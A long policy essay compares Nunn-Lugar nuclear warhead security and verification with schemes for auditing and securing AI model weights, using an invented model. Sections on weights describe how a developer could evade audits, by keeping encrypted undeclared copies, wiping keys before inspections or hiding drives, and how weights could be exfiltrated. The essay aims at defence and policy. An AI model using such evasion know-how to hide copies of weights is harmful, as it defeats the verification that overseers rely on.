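The Nunn-Lugar programme helped the 12th GUMO count its warheads but never gave the United States the results. Keeping good records and proving to an outsider that they are good are separate tasks, and a government may welcome help with its records while refusing to show them to anyone.

### What Washington could know

In April 1995 Russia signed the agreements under which the United States supplied fences and, later, the computerised inventory. That June, American officials presented a draft agreement for a confidential exchange of totals, including how many warheads each country held and how many it had dismantled each year since 1980. According to the US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), the Russians declined to discuss the draft, although President Yeltsin had agreed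 to exchange such information the previous September. They were also not interested in a similar proposal in 2000.

The inventory network did not let the United States check Russia's warhead count, because the 12th GUMO kept the Americans out of the finished command centre. Moon's account for the Stimson Center describes technical talks from 1995 to 2013 that covered how the system worked but not serial numbers, dismantlement schedules or current operations. Moon argues that each country should now be confident that the other can track its own warheads. That is reasonable, but a country that can count its warheads may still misreport the number, and Russia did not report one.

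Arms treaties helped only with strategic weapons. Hafemeister explains in *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency* that negotiators limited missiles, submarines and bombers because these are much larger than warheads and much harder to hide. The START treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile. Inspectors could check up to ten missiles a year, at most two at any one base, and the host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing them. No treaty limited or counted the warheads in storage. Inspectors would have learned little about tactical weapons by counting launchers, since most of the launchers for those weapons had other uses.

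The pledges of 1991 and 1992 included no inspections, so, as Hafemeister notes, it is not known whether Russia fully carried them out. He cites a CIA estimate that Russia had promised to destroy between 5,000 and 15,000 warheads. Critics later accused Russia of redeploying some tactical weapons. Russia denied it, and there were no agreed figures to settle the dispute.

American officials therefore knew roughly where the strategic launchers were, that the tactical weapons had left the other republics, and that Russia had a modern system for tracking what it had. They did not know how many tactical warheads Russia had started with, had destroyed or still had. In 2005 the National Research Council still gave the CIA's 1992 margin of error, plus or minus 5,000 warheads, and attributed most of it to tactical weapons. It also cited official testimony from 2002, so ten years of cooperation had apparently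 not narrowed the margin.

### Forty real warheads and 32 fakes

If Russia had let inspectors in, they would have needed a way to tell a real warhead from a dummy. Otherwise, a government that had promised to dismantle a weapon could take apart a fake and keep the real one.

The United States tested inspections of warhead dismantlement on its own weapons between 1967 and 1969. Inspectors followed 40 warheads and 32 fakes through four American plants, from disassembly to the melting of the uranium parts. They could watch everything, and carried cameras, scales, Geiger counters and other radiation detectors. Hafemeister reports the conclusion that this much access would reveal classified information, although the organisers thought redesigned buildings and equipment could protect it.

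Later researchers tried to keep inspectors from seeing the design at all. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays, and the pattern of energies depends on what a warhead contains and how its parts fit together. A machine can record this pattern for a warhead that everyone accepts as genuine, then compare other warheads with the recording, which is called a template. In tests at an American weapons plant, a system built by Sandia gave scores of 0.6 to 1.0 when a weapon matched its template and at least 7.7 when it was of another type, so a cutoff of two or three would have separated them easily.

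The pattern is secret, because a weapon designer could learn a lot from it. The machine therefore sits behind an information barrier, a shielded case that lets out only a pass or a fail, for example as a green or red light. This makes the host worry that the machine contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors worry that it always shows green. The National Research Council suggests that the host build several identical machines and let the inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart.

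Inspectors can rely on a template only if it was made from a real warhead. They can reduce the risk of a fake by picking the warhead from a missile on duty, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. Without a template, a machine can test for general properties. An American prototype checked six, including whether an object contained more than half a kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium. The designers set this threshold well below what they believed a typical weapon contains, to avoid revealing the real amount, but a low threshold also makes a convincing dummy cheaper to build.

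American scientists demonstrated the prototype to Russian colleagues in August 2000. It was meant for a store at Mayak, in Russia, that the United States was helping to pay for and that would hold plutonium from dismantled warheads. Russia then decided to reshape the plutonium before storing it, which hid the warheads' design but also removed some of the evidence that the plutonium had come from them. The equipment worked, but by early 2005 the two governments still had not agreed on how to monitor the store, mostly for political reasons.

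### Tags, seals and a factory gate

After testing a warhead's radiation once, inspectors can attach a tag, which identifies the container, and a seal, which shows whether anyone has opened it. They then don't need to repeat the test each time they see the same warhead. A clamped bundle of optical fibres can serve as both tag and seal, because light passing through it makes a pattern that is extremely hard to copy. Tags also make surprise visits more effective, because a single warhead without a valid tag is evidence of cheating, however few warheads the inspectors have checked.

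Inspectors can also check what enters and leaves a site. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors were stationed at a missile plant in Votkinsk, where they could measure everything that went in or out and X-ray any container large enough to hold a banned missile. The National Research Council thinks this would be harder at a warhead depot, because warheads are much smaller and easier to disguise.

### Committing to a secret list

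Inspections need a list to check, and governments dislike handing one over because it could serve an enemy as a list of targets. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, note that most states remain reluctant to declare their inventories. Cryptography allows a government to fix its list now and reveal it later, a little at a time:

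1. The holder writes one line for each warhead, with its serial number, type, depot, bunker and status, and adds a long random number to each line.
2. It computes a hash of each line and gives the inspectors only the hashes. This is called a commitment.
3. At some later date the inspectors pick one of the hashes, and the holder shows them the line behind it, including the random number.
4. The inspectors hash the line themselves. If the result matches the hash they already have, the holder has not changed the line since it made the commitment.
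5. They go to the bunker and check that the warhead is there, that its serial number is right and, if they doubt it, that it is real.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if there were 10,000 possible serial numbers, 500 bunkers and ten types of warhead, there would be only 50 million combinations, and a computer could hash them all in less than a minute to see which ones matched.

The holder can reduce the whole list to one hash, using a method that Philippe, Glaser and Felten describe in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The holder hashes each line, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. A diplomat could bring that hash to the first meeting on a piece of paper. To prove that one line out of 1,024 was on the list, the holder has to reveal that line and ten hashes, which disclose nothing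 about the other warheads.

The example is North Korea, divided into a grid of 151,200 points. The government commits to an entry for every point, even if the entry only records that nothing is there. If American intelligence suspects an undeclared site, the Americans name the point and the North Koreans have to reveal the entry they committed to. If the entry is empty, inspectors visit the place. This tests whether the list is complete, but only at places that somebody already suspects.

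Another advantage of committing early is that a government has to decide whether to lie while it still has a large arsenal and does not know which lines inspectors will ask about. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), suggests that a state could do something similar without a treaty. The state would commit to a limit on its missiles, let a public random number generator pick some silos, and show by satellite that they were empty.

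### What 20 random checks can find

Suppose a list has 100 entries, of which five are false, perhaps because the warheads are dummies. Inspectors choose 20 entries at random and check them on site. The chance that they catch at least one false entry is

1 − (95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98 × … × 76/81) = 0.68

Each fraction is the chance that the next entry they draw is true, given that all the earlier ones were. The inspectors therefore have a 68 per cent chance of catching the lie after visiting a fifth of the warheads. If they return the next year and draw a new sample of 20, their chance over the two years rises to about 90 per cent.

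| Entries checked, out of 100 | Chance of a catch if 5 are false | Chance of a catch if 1 is false | Chance of finding an unlisted warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 10% | 0 |
| 20 | 68% | 20% | 0 |
| 45 | 95% | 45% | 0 |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The length of the list matters little. If 500 of 10,000 entries were false, 20 checks would still have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. A single false entry is much harder to catch, so sampling works best against large-scale cheating.

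The last column is zero because inspectors draw entries from the list, and an unlisted warhead has no entry. They can do a little better by choosing listed bunkers instead and counting everything inside. That would reveal an extra warhead in a bunker they chose, but not one stored in a building that isn't on the list.

Clean results should therefore reassure inspectors about the entries on the list, but not about stores missing from it. If inspectors first thought there was a 10 per cent chance that five of the 100 entries were false, 20 clean checks would reduce that to about 3 per cent. If they also thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a secret store elsewhere, that estimate should still be 10 per cent after they had checked all 100 entries.

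### A warhead passport made of hashes

A list of commitments describes the inventory on a single day, so it goes out of date as warheads move. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) implements the James Martin Center's design for chained warhead passports in working software.

Whenever a warhead moves or technicians work on it, its owner sends the other government a commitment to the new entry in the warhead's passport. Each column of the passport is a separate field that the owner can reveal on its own, and one field holds the hash of the warhead's previous entry. At agreed intervals, the other government picks some commitments and asks for particular fields. If it asks for the place and the hash, it learns that the new entry and the previous one concern the same warhead, and can sometimes work out where that warhead was before. Until then, it cannot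 tell how many warheads there are.

The new element is a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data showing that a statement is true without revealing why. Each commitment comes with a proof that the hidden entry obeys the treaty's rules. For example, the rules might allow 72 to 80 hours for a certain rail journey and permit dismantlement only at named plants. If a blizzard delays the train by a day, the owner cannot produce the normal proof and must declare and explain an exception.

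On a rented server, the software took about 37 minutes to prepare each proof, but checking one took only about 23 milliseconds. At 10,000 updates a day, a government would have to store only about 22 gigabytes over 30 years. Each entry is hashed with both an American and a Russian method, so neither government has to trust the other's method.

The proof can show that an entry follows the rules, but not that the warhead exists. Perry relies on the national inventory systems for that, and argues that governments have good reasons to keep them accurate, because errors could lead to lost weapons and foreign intelligence might notice false records. This argument is convincing for a large part of an arsenal, but less so for 20 warheads that a government never entered. Perry accepts that the system would have to work alongside inspections.

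### Checking declared weights

The methods for checking a list work better on weights than on warheads. Suppose the developer of the invented model Heron commits to a list of its 32 stored copies. An auditor picks an entry, the developer reveals it, and a computer at the site hashes the file. The auditor sees only a pass or a fail, which reveals nothing about the weights, so the developer gets an information barrier with little extra work. Hashing all 32 copies at two gigabytes per second would take about eight hours, so the auditor has little need to sample.

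The barrier matters more for weights than for warheads, because an audit that let the auditor read the file would create a new way to steal the model. The auditor also has to trust the computer that does the hashing. Choosing one machine to use and another to take apart should work for weights too.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the one on the list. The developer could have listed a worthless file under Heron's name, perhaps to keep Heron after promising to delete it. To check, the auditor can have the listed file loaded onto chips, ask the model some questions, and compare its replies with those of the public service. This resembles choosing a warhead from a missile on duty, because both checks rely on something in actual use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using protected hardware to show that the weights under test are the same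 ones that the developer deploys.

Hardware of this kind can also report on the 85 running copies. The attestation that a key server checks before releasing a key could also go to an auditor, who would learn which program and weights each machine had loaded. Heron's developer could also prove that each loading followed agreed rules. With 170 loadings a day, and at the speed of Perry's software, producing these proofs would occupy about five servers full time.

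Attestation covers only the machines that take part. The party that might cheat also owns the hardware and has plenty of time to open the cases. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. An auditor could at least seal the cases to make tampering riskier.

Tags and seals on the disks themselves are useful in some places, such as Heron's backup vault, where a disk lies unplugged in a box and an intact seal is good evidence that nobody has read it. Seals are less useful on a disk in a running server, because someone can copy the contents over the network without breaking the seal.

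### Inspecting data centres and watching connections

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras. The same study says governments could start doing this immediately, although it requires physical access. Newer chips might report their own location by answering signals from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. But if someone extracts the chip's secret key, another device near the server can answer in its place.

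Counting chips does not show how many copies of a model's weights exist. Inspectors could find all 680 of the chips that run Heron and still miss a copy that an engineer left on a spare disk.

Surprise inspections would also be less effective for model weights than for nuclear weapons. Once inspectors chose a nuclear storage site, the host would have to stop all movement of weapons until they had finished, and a truck trying to leave would be obvious. A developer with an undeclared, encrypted copy of the weights could remotely destroy the key before the inspectors arrived. They would find only meaningless data on the disk, and the developer might well have another copy elsewhere.

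Monitoring a site's network connections is the digital equivalent of watching the gate at Votkinsk. Inspectors there could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile, because cutting a missile into smaller pieces would destroy it. An auditor can't ignore small messages, because a weights file can be split into a million pieces and reassembled without loss. At sites that have little reason to send out data, such as the vault or a closed research network, an auditor's meter on the cable could show that a terabyte has not left. At a public service, the auditor would have to distinguish stolen weights from millions of legitimate answers, which are usually encrypted.

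*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a different use for limits on connections. A group of, say, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only slow links to the outside. The chips could then answer questions, but the outside links would be too slow for them to join in training a large model. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any code. This would help verify what the chips are doing, but not how many copies of the weights exist.

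Most of these tools are unfinished. According to the study, the great majority of the approaches it covers need years of research. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked developing audit protocols for AI companies seventh in importance among the tasks ahead.

### Proving that a copy is gone

Suppose Heron's developer agrees to delete the copy in cloud region C and an auditor wants proof. The developer could have hidden or renamed the file, so failing to find it would not prove it was deleted.

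A better test is to fill the disk. For a four-terabyte disk, the auditor sends four terabytes of random data, which no program can compress. The auditor then sends a new random number and asks for a hash of that number followed by everything on the disk. The machine can compute the right hash only if it has kept all the random data, which leaves no room for Heron. Sending the data over a ten-gigabit connection takes about 53 minutes.

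The auditor has to disconnect the machine from everything else during the test, or it could store the random data on another machine. The auditor also needs to know the drive's true capacity, because solid-state drives usually have a few per cent of spare space that ordinary programs cannot reach. On a four-terabyte drive this might be 280 gigabytes, so four such drives could together conceal Heron's compressed file. Shredding the disk while the auditor watches is probably simpler. The test is worth using on a chip's memory, however, because shredding the chip would destroy hardware that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

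A developer can use these methods to prove fairly easily that one copy of the weights is gone, but it is much harder to prove that no others remain, because the developer may have recently made another copy.

### A drive in a drawer

Even for nuclear weapons, undeclared stocks are the largest challenge for monitoring, according to the National Academies study. It found that inspectors could check declared stocks with high confidence. Radiation detectors are little help in finding hidden warheads from a distance. In 1989 Soviet and American scientists flew a helicopter with neutron detectors past a nuclear missile on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*. Hafemeister reports that at 30 metres the signal was two to three times the level needed for detection. The signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the helicopter would probably have missed the warhead from much more than 50 metres away.

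A hidden warhead needs guards, a secure building, special vehicles and technicians who come to replace parts, and satellites or informers may notice any of these. Each warhead also contains plutonium or uranium that some plant had to produce. This sets an upper limit on how many warheads could exist, and investigators can compare the plants' records with the declared total.

Heron has no such limit. Its compressed file fits on one portable drive, and even a ten-terabyte model needs only a few. The drives emit no radiation that would distinguish them from other drives, they need no maintenance, and one person can keep them in a drawer. The method with the map of North Korea also fails, because inspectors who suspect that a copy is in a particular city still don't know where in the city to look. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security made the related point in CyberScoop's *Does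 the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* in 2023 that a single person leaking a model is enough.

The best chance of finding a hidden copy is probably that somebody reveals it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective for verifying many kinds of claim. They would work better against a company that has to involve several engineers in the deception than against one person who keeps a copy on a drive.

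### Using a model on a large scale

A hidden copy of a model is easier to detect when somebody runs it for many users. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments limit the training of new models. It argues that such limits can be verified because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model. Verification would combine sales records, monitoring of electricity use, inspections of suspicious sites and reports from whistleblowers. The same evidence should help detect anyone running a stolen or undeclared model on a similar scale.

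If each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, the demand for electricity grows like this:

| Hidden use of Heron | Chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Stored on a drive | 0 | none |
| 1 running copy | 8 | 12 kilowatts |
| 80 running copies | 640 | about 1 megawatt |
| 10,000 running copies | 80,000 | 120 megawatts |

A site using 120 megawatts needs a large connection to the power grid and cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. Somebody also has to buy its 80,000 chips, which only a few companies make. But a one-megawatt site could pass for an ordinary data centre, and an operator could spread the 10,000 copies over 125 of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

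This would limit how much a state could do with an undeclared model, although a state with enough chips for declared work might run the model on some of those. It would do very little about a small group that needs only one copy, because eight chips are too few for anyone to miss and use only twelve kilowatts, about as much as a few electric ovens.

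## Who pays, who is helped and why a rival would agree

In 1992 Russia had very little money for the fences, computers and armoured blankets it needed to secure its warheads. The United States paid for many of them because a stolen Soviet warhead might have harmed Americans. The arrangement lasted 21 years, until Russia could afford to do the work alone. The largest AI developers can already afford security, so a government that wants them to protect their weights better has to offer something other than money or order them to do it.

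### The law of 1991

Senators Nunn and Lugar attached their proposal to a bill about a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and the Senate passed it by 86 votes to 8. Their supporters warned that someone might seize, steal or sell Soviet weapons, and that the danger could spread far beyond the old Soviet borders. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012) quotes Joe Biden, then a senator, saying that the United States would be "assisting ourselves".

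Under the *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991*, the president could transfer up to $400 million from funds that Congress had already given the Pentagon for 1992. The programme therefore competed with other military spending from the start, although the president could not take money that the defence secretary considered essential to readiness. Before a government could receive help with destroying weapons, the president had to certify that it was committed to:

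- spending a substantial amount of its own money on dismantling or destroying the weapons
- forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the weapons it destroyed
- not reusing fissile material or other parts from destroyed weapons in new ones
- helping the United States to verify destruction carried out under the programme
- complying with arms control agreements
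- respecting human rights, including the protection of minorities.

The president had to certify only a commitment, which is easier to establish than performance. The fourth condition covered only destruction under the programme, so it gave Americans no general right to inspect Russia's dismantling plants. But the conditions covered so many subjects that a dispute about one could hold up work on another. In 2002 the Bush administration's doubts about chemical and biological weapons interrupted American visits to warhead depots. The work resumed after the president waived the conditions, and American teams were still upgrading warhead sites in 2006. Congress repealed the conditions in 2007.

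Other clauses made the law easier to defend at home. The programme was to use American technology and technicians where feasible, which meant American firms would receive much of the money. The president was to encourage recipients to repay the cost in oil, strategic materials or industrial goods, though he could decide how far to insist. He also had to notify Congress 15 days before committing any money and report every quarter on how he had spent it.

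Before Congress acted, Gorbachev asked for Western help dismantling weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015), Russia in 1992 lacked the money and the political will to secure its weapons and nuclear materials on its own. Russia didn't have to tell the Americans how many warheads it had, which it would probably have refused to do however much aid they offered.

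### What the money bought

By 2012 Congress had appropriated more than $13 billion for this kind of work in the former Soviet Union, or about $620 million a year. The totals are easy to misread because some cover only the Pentagon's programme and others include those of the Energy and State Departments.

| US fiscal year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Up to $400 million | The Pentagon's first year |
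| 1992 to 1998 | $300 million to $400 million a year | The Pentagon's programme |
| 1992 to 2012 | Over $13 billion in total | Three departments, in the former Soviet Union |
| 2013 | About $1.65 billion | All departments, worldwide |
| 2016 | $358.5 million | The Pentagon's programme, worldwide |

The figure for the programme's first seven years comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*, and the later figures come from the Service's 2012 and 2015 reports.

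Only a small part of the money protected warheads. GAO counted $920 million up to September 2006, about 7 per cent of the $13 billion, and the computerised inventory cost less than 1 per cent. The departments also paid to destroy missiles and other delivery systems, build a plant to destroy chemical weapons, guard uranium and plutonium, and support weapons scientists who might otherwise have sold what they knew.

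The clearest political result is that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had returned all their strategic warheads to Russia by the end of 1996, though aid was only one reason. For tactical warheads, the measurable results are mostly equipment and buildings, such as the 42 sites on the inventory network. No one has established that any were lost, but nobody can measure how many thefts the equipment prevented, if any.

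The spending could still have been sensible. If a nuclear explosion in a city would do a trillion dollars of damage, $920 million is worth paying to reduce the chance of one by about a tenth of a percentage point. Fences, alarms and a working inventory plausibly did that much, though this is a judgement.

### Freed money, late deliveries and closed gates

Some members of Congress called the programme foreign aid and wanted to spend the money on American forces. Others argued that if the United States paid to guard and dismantle old Soviet weapons, Moscow could spend its own money on new ones. Supporters replied to both groups that the programme made Americans safer, whoever else gained from it.

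How much money the aid freed depends on what Russia would have spent without it. Suppose a depot needs a $10 million fence, and the Russian government would otherwise have built one for $2 million. If the United States pays for the better fence, the depot gains $8 million worth of security and Russia has $2 million to spend on something else, possibly a missile. If Russia would have paid the full $10 million anyway, the aid frees all of it and adds no security.

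In the 1990s Russia was probably close to the first case or below it. The defence ministry was late paying its guards, and some American fencing stayed in its crates because nobody would pay to install it. By 2012 Russia was able and willing to pay for much of the work, so the objection was much stronger.

The programme started slowly, as its critics said. Many members of Congress had expected American officials to travel to the four republics that had nuclear weapons and quickly make the weapons safe. The Congressional Research Service's 2012 report gives several reasons for the delay. Several departments in Washington had to agree on a policy. Then, before the United States could spend anything in a recipient country, it had to negotiate an "umbrella agreement" covering the legal position of American staff and the customs rules for equipment. Mistrust and secrecy made these talks harder.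 The Clinton administration set up a commission under the American vice president and the Russian prime minister, and spending rose sharply by the mid-1990s.

That is a better defence against the charge of bad management than against the charge of lateness. The first armoured blankets arrived two months after the last tactical weapons had left Ukraine. An emergency programme needs its legal agreements in place before the emergency, and in 1992 there were none.

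The supporters had weaker answers on access and upkeep. The Pentagon could have refused to send any equipment until Russia admitted inspectors, but the depots would then have stayed as they were. Instead, it sent some equipment and accepted that it could not see all of it in use. GAO gave an example of the harm this could lead to, in which equipment fell into disrepair while Russia kept American teams away.

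### How the arrangement ended in Russia

The 1992 umbrella agreement with Russia was due to expire on 17 June 2013. In mid-2012 the United States proposed extending it with most of the original terms, but in October Russian officials indicated they were prepared to let it lapse. The Congressional Research Service explains that Russia could by then pay for many of the projects itself, and that its officials did not want American contractors at sensitive military sites, even if refusing them meant losing the money.

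Three days before the deadline, the two governments signed a narrower protocol under an agreement that European countries already used for nuclear clean-up work. It allowed some cooperation on uranium, plutonium and old submarines to continue. The Russian defence ministry took no part, so American help with moving and guarding warheads ended. In late 2014, after Russia's attack on Ukraine, Russia told the United States that it would no longer accept help securing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium either. Congress's defence bill for 2016 then barred the Energy Department from using its nuclear non-proliferation funds for new contracts with Russia or aid to it, unless the energy secretary waived the ban.

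The programme survived by expanding to other countries. In 2004 it helped Albania destroy chemical weapons, its first use outside the former Soviet Union, and it later paid for work in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. The programme had begun with nuclear warheads, but by November 2015 biological dangers accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the Pentagon's funding request for it. It still depended on the host country's consent. During the Syrian civil war, American officials thought they would probably need ground troops to secure the country's chemical weapons without that consent.

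### Why a rich developer may spend too little

For model weights, the simplest arrangement is for a government to help developers in its own country. These developers are generally not poor, but they may still spend too little on security because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

Suppose better protection for the invented model Heron would cost $300 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. A theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business and everybody else $20 billion. The developer's expected saving is 6 per cent of $2 billion, or $120 million a year, so it would lose money by paying for the protection. The expected saving for everyone together is 6 per cent of $22 billion, or $1.32 billion a year, so the protection is well worth having.

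The government could close the gap by paying the missing $180 million, ordering the developer to buy the protection, or making the developer liable for more of the damage. Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company can go bankrupt before paying for them. The United States had to pay in 1992 because it could not pass laws for Russia. A government can choose any of the three options for its own companies, and an order costs taxpayers much less than a grant.

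The old objection that aid frees money for other uses also applies more strongly here. If a developer would have bought the protection anyway, a grant leaves it with more to spend on training a more capable model. Public money makes more sense for measures that no company would buy for itself, or for small developers that can't afford protection.

A government can offer developers help that money can't buy. It can investigate applicants for sensitive jobs more thoroughly than a company can, warn developers about particular attackers, and send its own specialists to test their defences. Developers may hesitate to accept the specialists, because anyone skilled enough to test the defences could also steal the weights. The 12th GUMO worried about American visitors for much the same reason.

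American policy has so far involved more review than funding. *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), circulated in the US House of Representatives and dated June, has a section on a report about the security of model weights, data centres and open-source software. A report would be a useful start, but Congress went straight to authorising money in 1991.

In August the Trump administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier models but did not publish it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), companies would submit models for a 30-day review, and the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs and limits on employee access. This could be good custody practice, but if the review requires a separate copy, it also adds a site to the developer's inventory. Companies that work with published weights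 told Fortune that they did not know whether they could submit their models, and some feared that customers would prefer government-approved products. A security programme that only large companies can join may give them an advantage over the smaller companies that need help most.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Later reports list Musk's company as SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: technical controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board to oversee the rest.

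Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to a schedule. By 31 December, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold the board committee's first meeting.

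| | Nunn-Lugar law, 1991 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to improve security or safety | Governments in the former Soviet Union | Six companies |
| Who pays | The United States, with some spending by the recipient | The companies |
| Legal force | A law, plus an agreement with each recipient | A voluntary promise |
| Who checks the work | American officials, where the recipient lets them in | An auditor whom the company hires |
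| Who receives the reports | Congress | The company's own board |

The accord may do little to protect model weights. The controls Mascellino describes concern what models can do, whether they behave as intended and whether they break into other systems. None specifically addresses theft of the weights. A company could include weight security in its minimum standards and ask its auditor to test it, but it could also leave it out and still keep its promise.

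The deadlines are mostly for starting work, and the auditors have no date by which they must finish. Hiring an auditor by 31 December matters only if the auditor is then put to work, just as a fence delivered to a Russian depot matters only if someone installs it. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. Trump called the accord morally binding, and the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A law could require the auditor to report to someone outside the company.

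### Locks for a rival

Helping a rival country's developers is closer to what the United States did in Russia, and much harder to justify to voters. It also has a precedent older than the Nunn-Lugar programme. During the Cold War the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, because an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses this case to argue that the United States might want to make Chinese AI safer in its own interest, though the argument concerns AI safety in general more than the theft of weights.

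The United States did not share the locks with everyone. American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over launches, raising the total risk. RAND adds that cooperation with Pakistan and China was harder because specialists had not had earlier contact, even though other circumstances favoured it. Cooperation with the Soviets went better partly because the two sides' experts already knew each other. RAND therefore suggests that American and Chinese specialists meet now, even if they have nothing ambitious to agree on yet.

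RAND worries most that many safety methods also improve a model. Training a model on human ratings can make it follow its developer's values, whatever those are. A test of whether a model can help with hacking can also be used to train it to hack. Research on how models work inside has led to more efficient designs in a few cases. China's skilled researchers would probably discover most of these methods anyway, but RAND thinks even a few months' lead could matter. It considers rules, risk management and incident reporting safer subjects for talks.

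Methods for protecting weights are less troublesome in this respect, because securing a file doesn't make the model more capable. The Pakistani objection still applies in a weaker form, since a developer that trusts its security may store copies in more places, or train a dangerous model it would otherwise have thought too risky to keep.

Some security methods reveal little about the defences of the country that shares them. A good encryption method stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret, and a rival learns almost nothing from hearing that two people must approve each copy of a model's weights. RAND's 2024 list of protective measures is public, so Chinese developers can already follow much of it without an agreement.

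Sharing details about detection is riskier. If Heron's developer told a rival that its alarm goes off when outgoing data reaches a tenth of the connection's capacity, a spy would send data out at a hundredth. Using the same equipment is risky too, because the rival's engineers can take their own machines apart, find a flaw and use it against the country that supplied the design.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, faster progress on dangerous capabilities and back doors in jointly built systems among the dangers of such cooperation. Russian experts were worried about back doors when they went to read Oracle's code. A similar inspection might reassure a Chinese developer about American software, though inspecting chips is much harder.

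### When the helper is also a likely thief

The United States did not intend to steal Russian warheads, so it lost very little when Russia guarded them better. But governments do have reasons to steal one another's model weights. The strongest attackers on RAND's scale are states, presumably including the United States and China. If American specialists made a Chinese developer's weights impossible to steal, they would also shut out American intelligence.

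Help is worth giving if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *C* + *E* + *A*

Here *p*₀ is the chance that a third party steals the rival's model if the helper gives no help, *p*₁ is the chance if it does, and *H* is the harm the theft would do to the helper. On the other side, *C* is the cost of the help, *E* is the value of the intelligence the helper gives up, and *A* is the advantage the rival gains.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the help cuts the chance of theft from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, and that the theft would cost the helper $10 billion. The left side is then 3 per cent of $10 billion, or $300 million. If the help costs $100 million, it is worthwhile only if the lost intelligence and the rival's advantage are together worth less than $200 million. *E* was close to zero for Soviet warheads, but it may be the largest term for weights, and the officials who know its size would keep it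 secret.

Cooperation is therefore most plausible against weaker thieves. Both governments might want every developer to be safe from criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, roughly RAND's SL3, while each keeps its best defences to itself. But defences against these thieves overlap with defences against states, because a check that catches a dishonest employee also catches one who works for a foreign intelligence service.

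A warning system would reveal less. If thieves took a dangerous model, its developer could send the other government the file's hash, so that both countries' hosting sites could block exact copies. The developer would have to admit that its defences had failed, but not explain how they worked. China may have useful experience here, since RAND notes that all three of the country's existing AI regulations in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting.

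### What made the bargain possible in 1991

Russia was short of money, which the United States could offer. The leading AI developers are not, and the best substitutes for domestic developers are things only a government can provide, such as thorough vetting and secret intelligence. A government can also refuse to buy from companies with poor security. The United States has no good substitute to offer a rival's developers. Chinese companies lack advanced chips, which American export controls restrict, but giving them chips in exchange for better security would directly increase the power of the models that Washington fears.

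In 1992 the American and Russian governments both had reason to fear that terrorists or criminals would obtain a warhead. A similar fear may be emerging for AI. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) cites American press reports that a planned US-China summit would discuss the misuse of open-source tools by people outside governments, though neither government had confirmed this. It considers models with published weights a promising subject for cooperation and names China's DeepSeek-v4 and Kimi-K2.5 among them. Better security would be useless for those models because their weights are already public, so the American and Chinese governments would have to discuss what companies should publish.

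State ownership also made the bargain simpler. The 12th GUMO answered to one government, and an agreement with that government could cover every depot it ran. Model weights belong to many companies, and other companies hold copies. Amazon, which in 2025 kept copies of other developers' models in its own accounts, is not one of the six signatories of the White House Accord. Within its own country, a government can largely use law in place of ownership. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced their removal from public access. A government with that power can presumably also require better security for weights. It has no such power over a foreign developer, though the developer's own government may.

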